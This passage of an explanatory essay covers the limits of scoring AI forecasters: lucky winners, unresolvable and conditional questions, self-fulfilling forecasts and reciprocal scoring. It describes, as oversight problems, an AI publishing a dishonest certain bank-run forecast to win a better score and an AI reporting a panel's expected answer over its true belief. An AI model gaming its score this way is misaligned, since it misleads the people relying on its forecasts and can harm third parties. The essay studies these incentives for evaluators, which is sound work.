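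When events share a cause, a worse forecaster can also get the best score. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a series has a 2/3 chance or every event has a 1/3 chance. A forecaster that doesn't know the result should give each event 50%, for an average logarithmic score of −0.69 in natural logarithms. One that always says 2/3 averages −0.64 if the coin favours it and −0.87 if not, which is worse overall, at about −0.75. But if another forecaster always says 1/3, one of those two will almost certainly beat the 50% forecaster in a long series. A developer who picks the best-scoring of many models after one eventful year may be picking one that scored well by luck.

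Waiting works less well for long-range questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about long-term risks to humanity. Three years later it could assess them on 38 near-term questions, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That is about a tenth of the 384 in the example, and the answers could not show who was right about the end of the century.

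In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's AI gives a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040. By then its developers will have replaced it many times, so the outcome will come too late to train it. The AI also writes in its explanation that the US doesn't systematically track colds across the population, so even in 2040 nobody may be able to tell whether infections have halved.

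An overseer can train and test the AI on questions that resolve within weeks and hope the skill carries over to questions that take decades. This relies on the same kind of generalization as going from standard decks to unusual ones, and short-range results can't show whether it will hold.

### Claims that never resolve

Waiting doesn't help with a claim about what would have happened otherwise, such as how pupils would have done if their town hadn't merged its schools. Some conceptual questions, such as whether the merger was fair to the pupils, don't have a resolution date either.

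Conditional forecasts don't get around this. The overseer can ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks, and how many if it doesn't, and score whichever forecast turns out to apply. But the difference between the two forecasts isn't the effect of the mandate. As *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains, governments may be more likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is bad.

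Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mask mandate, 400,000 people die in a severe epidemic and 100,000 in a mild one. A mandate cuts deaths by 10% in either case, and the government imposes it in 80% of severe epidemics and 20% of mild ones. The correct conditional forecasts are 306,000 deaths with a mandate and 160,000 without. An AI that gives these numbers will score as well as anyone can, but a reader who takes the difference as the policy's effect will wrongly conclude that the mandate causes 146,000 deaths.

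Deciding by lottery whether to impose the mandate would break this link, but governments seldom do that. AIs also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around November 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The institute was working on a new benchmark.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

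The guarantee behind proper scoring rules assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a forecast can affect the event.

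In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money, so the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest if it remains correct after publication, so that f(p) = p. This is true of 10%, 60% and 90%. Here is how those forecasts and two others would do:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
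|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is dishonest, since the AI knows the chance is 94.6%, and it will probably destroy a bank that would most likely have survived a forecast of 10%. The AI can have a reason to publish it without wanting a bank run, because extreme forecasts score well when they come true and publishing this one makes that likely.

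Mutual information also fails here, because whether the run happens now depends partly on the forecast. If the AI tosses a coin to choose between publishing 3% and 100%, its forecast carries about 0.64 bits of information about whether the run happens, even though the AI knew nothing about the bank beforehand.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast sometimes isn't the honest one, even when only one honest forecast exists. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulations used simple made-up relationships between forecasts and outcomes, so they don't show how large the error would be for real banks.

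For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules keep the best forecast as close to honest as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules penalize some errors far more than others, so the same small error might cost millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best forecast will be as close to honest as desired.

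Another approach is to stop rewarding the AI for influencing the outcome. The developer treats the probability produced by the last forecast as fixed, trains the AI to match it, and repeats the process. In the bank example, an AI that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and eventually settles at 10%, while one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. Both end up honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

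An AI that trains only on past events can't increase its reward by influencing them, so backtesting avoids creating an incentive to influence events, but it risks leaks. Live training avoids the leaks but creates the incentive if people act on the forecasts. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already trade on its forecasts and that this probably has a small effect on markets. Keeping forecasts secret until the event resolves would remove the incentive, but then nobody could use them to make decisions.

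### Predicting the other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for questions that resolve too late or never. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster based on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict that team's median is to do the same research.

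Unlike the peer prediction scores that measure mutual information, this method rewards agreement directly, so everyone could do well by giving the same lazy answer. For example, if asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, all the forecasters could say zero and win prizes. The researchers show that, in a simple model, careful research becomes the only stable outcome if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the work and everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same answer.

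They tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for matching the outcomes, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. These are the median errors on a standardised scale, where more negative is better:

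| Prize for | Error of central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the central forecasts, the two competing groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). Across the full range, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse (p = 0.03). These results are good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the superforecasters in the study were competing to match the outcomes, which kept their forecasts tied to the truth. If a question never resolves, each team can only try to match the other team's forecasts.

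The second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supports some of their conclusions, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives weaker support to their top single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although the version they considered was unusually strict.

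One part of the exercise did resolve, the forecast of total deaths in 2020 without any new policy. The median forecast was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. That error of 99,000 is more than twice the roughly 40,000 lives the forecasters expected the best package of policies to save. The actual figure was still within the range they considered plausible, and they could have been right about the differences between policies while wrong about the total. But nobody could have told from their agreement with each other that the total was so far off.

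Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that the others lack. Seven of the 19 who answered a survey afterwards said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. Karger and colleagues reply that private knowledge is rare in a large team. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

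That reply doesn't help an overseer whose AI knows more than everyone else. If the AI is 95% sure that a new kind of timber will fail within twenty years, but expects the panel to say 10%, it scores best by reporting 10%. It has the same incentive as an evaluation simulator, with the panel as the evaluator. A panel of equally capable AIs might also know about the timber, but it might make the same mistakes.

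*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scores on resolved questions. An organiser could choose forecasters with a good record of predicting how decks hold up over a few winters, then reward them for predicting one another's forecasts for the next fifty winters. If none of them knows about the weakness in the timber, they will agree with one another and win their prizes decades before the first deck collapses.
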